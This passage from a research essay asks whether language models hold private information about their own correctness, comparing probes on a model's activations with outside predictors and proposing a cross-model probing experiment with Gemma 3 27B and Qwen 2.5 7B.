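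One of Blandfort and Pawar's nine tests measured how well models did in different exam subjects. A model's predictions from the exact questions correlated with its results at 0.43, while other models' average results correlated with them at 0.83. Blandfort and Pawar estimated that only about 4% of the reliable variation between subjects was specific to one model, so even a model with perfect access to itself would have had very little private information to find at the subject level.

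Mayne and colleagues studied a model's explanations of single answers, and the network may still represent some of what led to an answer it has just given. Blandfort and Pawar studied rates across hundreds of situations, and they suggest that no single forward pass represents such a general tendency. A confidence rating also concerns a single answer, so the small positive result of Mayne and colleagues is more relevant to it, although that result concerns the reasons for an answer rather than whether the answer is correct.

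### The comparison missing at the post-answer position

Suppose the newline after Gemma's answer stored only how obscure the topic was. Steering along that direction would change the rating, and so would a swap with a question on a better-known topic. The signal would arise inside the network and help to cause the report, but an outsider could estimate obscurity from the question just as well. The interventions at the newline therefore don't show that Gemma has an advantage over an outsider. The relevant quantity is how much the signal adds to what the outsider can already predict:

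$$\text{private gain} = \text{AUROC}_{\text{outsider and own signal}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{outsider}}$$

In their study of error detection, Kumaran and colleagues used a weak outsider, a predictor based on the words and lengths of the question and answer. It reached an AUROC of only 0.564 for Gemma's verdicts. They did not test a second language model.

Whether a model's activations predict its correctness better than its visible text does can depend on how capable the reader of the text is. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) predicted correctness from a model's activations before the model had stated an answer. The activations reached an AUROC of 0.758, against 0.515 for surface features of the text. But once the comparison included fine-tuned language models as readers, the activations no longer beat every reader of the visible text.

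A model's activations can also be used to evaluate another model's finished answers. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) had four models read responses written by six others, and trained probes on the readers' activations to detect claims that the accompanying documents did not support. The probes reached AUROCs of 0.879 to 0.894, while the same four models scored only 0.418 to 0.728 when asked directly. Earlier probes on the writing model's own activations scored 0.803 to 0.857, but under different test conditions. The task also favours outsiders, because the evidence is in the documents rather than the writer's memory.

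No published study appears to have compared a model's own activations with another model's at the position after the answer, using the same question and answer. Ashuach and colleagues didn't examine activations past the end of the question. Xiao and colleagues showed the models the answer but compared whole models rather than activations at one token. Kumaran and colleagues traced the signal after the answer in Gemma and Qwen, but trained each model's probes only on that model's own activations.

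In a fairly simple experiment, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 2.5 7B would answer the same trivia questions, and each would then read both sets of answers without being told which model wrote them. Researchers would train four probes at the newline, one for each combination of reader and answerer, to predict whether the answer is correct. The formula for own-model advantage would then correct for Gemma's general superiority. A third model, fine-tuned on the same results, could serve as a strong reader of the text.

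The probes should predict correctness, not the rating. A probe on Gemma's activations would almost certainly predict Gemma's rating better than a probe on Qwen's would, because Gemma computes the rating from those activations. This could be true even if Gemma's activations held no more information than Qwen's about whether Gemma's answers are correct.

If Gemma's activations did predict its correctness better than outsiders could, researchers would still have to test whether its confidence rating uses the extra information. They could take pairs of answers that are equally likely to be right according to the outsiders' predictions but not according to a probe on Gemma's activations, and swap the newline vectors between them. If the ratings moved with the vectors, Gemma's stated confidence would depend on information missing from the outsiders' predictions. If the ratings didn't move, that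 information might be present at the newline without affecting the rating.
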